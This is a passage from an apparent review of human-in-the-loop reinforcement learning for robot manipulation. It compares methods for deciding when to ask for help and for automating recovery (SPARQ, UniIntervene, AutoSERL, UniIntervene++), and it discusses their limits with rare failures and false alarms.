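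Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin at all. Running right had always earned the reward, so the agent had never needed to detect the coin. This would explain why it passed the coin without any sign of uncertainty.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Simple measures of doubt clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun. An engineer therefore has to test a signal on the task itself rather than rely on its general record, and testing it on a rare event means staging that event.

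### Asking when progress stalls

Progress is another possible signal. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, people tended to step in when a robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) turns this habit into a rule called SPARQ. The agent asks for human input when its results worsen by more than a set amount or fail to improve for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait after each one.

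They tested the rule on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube:

| When the agent asks | Success | Budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with asking at every step, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was simple enough for help to be useful at almost any moment. An agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, so a typical attempt apparently lasted one or two steps. A longer task, in which a robot can get stuck halfway, would be a fairer test of SPARQ's rule for when to ask. The researchers had not yet repeated the experiment with different random seeds or on a real robot.

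### Recovering without the operator

A stalled robot often needs the same kind of help each time, which is to go back to a position from which the task can continue. *UniIntervene*, published in June 2026, automates both the decision to step in and the recovery for robots that learn with HIL-SERL. A model trained on earlier successes and failures estimates the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then computes a risk

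R = (1 − V) · [(ε − d₀) + w(ε − d₁) + w²(ε − d₂) + …]

Here d₀ is the latest change in V, d₁ is the change one step earlier, and so on over a fixed number of recent steps. The expected progress per step is ε, and w, between 0 and 1, gives older steps less weight. A robot exactly on schedule has an R of zero. If V is stuck at 0.4, with ε at 0.01 and w at 0.9, R is 0.006 after one step and about 0.039 after ten. The system therefore tolerates brief pauses, such as those needed to line up a part, and reacts to long ones.

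When the risk is high enough, the system searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar moment. Each entry includes a good position that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and a separate policy steers the arm towards the matching entry's position. Without these remembered positions, the system detected stalls just as accurately, but average success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85%.

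UniIntervene reduced human control by 57% compared with HIL-SERL alone. The paper also reports a relative gain of 8.6% in average success, but that is only seven more successes in 100 test attempts and could be due to chance. A rival system that tried to predict failures reduced human control by 28%, and its success rate was lower than HIL-SERL's. It had particular trouble with failures that were hard to see, such as a memory card not quite in its slot.

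Liu et al. need no record of earlier takeovers. Their system, AutoSERL, published in July 2026, derives all its help from one demonstration:

- **Return to the path.** If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the current stretch of the demonstrated path, the system moves it to the nearest point, as long as that point lies ahead.
- **Try again.** If the robot advances less than 5 mm in 20 steps while working close to the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.
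- **Stop helping.** Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off for the rest of training.

The tasks were inserting a USB connector and a plug, hanging three objects on hooks, and pulling a drawer open. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on every task. The table compares its training time with the time HIL-SERL needed to reach the same score, and shows how many times three other methods succeeded in 50 attempts. SERL, the underlying learning method without interventions, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL. MILES is an imitation method that, like AutoSERL, uses one demonstration.

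| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL | Behaviour cloning | MILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB connector | 8 min | 6 min | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 | 2 | 33 |
| Hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 | 37 | 42 |
| Correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 | 35 | 0 |

So one demonstration replaced both the other 19 and the operator's steering. On the plug task, the trained policy also improved on the demonstration, taking 54 steps instead of 99. But a person still had to mark whether attempts had succeeded, and the researchers did not vary the starting conditions in these comparisons. In a separate test on the plug task, they moved the starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still did better than SERL.

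The rules also depend on one another. Without the replay, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the pull towards the path could lead the robot into a position close to failure and leave it there.

### Help that changes as the robot improves

The rules in these systems stay the same while the robot improves, a weakness that *UniIntervene++* addressed in October 2026. Its scheduler learns which of three controllers to use at each stage of an attempt: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back towards a demonstration, or a program that locates the objects and carries out a plan built from simple movements. The scheduler receives a small penalty for using either of the last two. It also periodically runs the policy without help to test what it can do, and these tests get longer as the policy passes them.

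The researchers compared the four systems on five tasks, with 60 test attempts per task:

| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene again saved much human effort, but it no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL. AutoSERL fell ten points behind HIL-SERL, although the two had matched in Liu et al.'s own tests. In one of AutoSERL's failures, the gripper closed beside a ring instead of around it. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot made the carrying motion without the ring. Liu et al. acknowledge that a single demonstration can't supply recoveries for many different kinds of failure.

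UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again because its program included that step. The robot still had help, human or automatic, for 56% of its training steps, so most of the work of helping it had moved from the operator to software. When the researchers removed the program, success fell to zero on both tasks tested. Training with almost no human control therefore depends on engineers who can write a workable plan for the task beforehand.

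### Trouble that looks like progress

These systems suit rare states that the agent causes itself and that resemble earlier trouble. If a gear slips and the arm stalls against the shaft, UniIntervene can raise an alarm, and it can recover if its memory holds a similar slip. A slip that happens once in 1,000 attempts may not be in that memory. AutoSERL would probably replay the insertion with the gear still tilted, much as it went through the motions of carrying the missing ring. The learned Blocker in the Atari games and GUIDE's learned scorer have a similar limit, because each was trained on the situations that a person happened to judge.

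A technician's hand in the workspace may not cause a stall. As the arm carries the gear towards the shaft, V rises on schedule and R stays at zero until the gripper hits the hand. AutoSERL could even make a collision more likely. The demonstrated path avoids obstacles present during recording, but not a hand that arrives later. If the policy swerved more than 2 cm from the path to avoid the hand, the system would steer the gripper back towards the path.

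The UniIntervene paper says that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. But an operator who controls the robot less than 1% of the time has little to do between emergencies, and the Tempe crash suggests that people watch poorly under those conditions.

A detector of unfamiliar observations could flag the hand without having seen one before. The robot would then have to stop before asking for help, because the gripper could reach the hand before a person could react. In the theory, nothing happens until the mentor answers. A robot arm can usually approximate this by freezing, but a car at motorway speed can't.

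False alarms would be another problem. Suppose the detector catches every hand but also flags 1% of ordinary steps. With 100 steps per episode, the mentor would get about one needless question per episode. If a hand appears once in 10,000 episodes, the mentor would answer "carry on" about 10,000 times for each "stop", and people are especially likely to miss something that rare. A stricter detector that flagged one ordinary step in 10,000 would reduce the needless questions to about 100 for each hand that appears, but it would also be more likely to miss the hand, which may fill as little of the camera image as the coin did of the screen.
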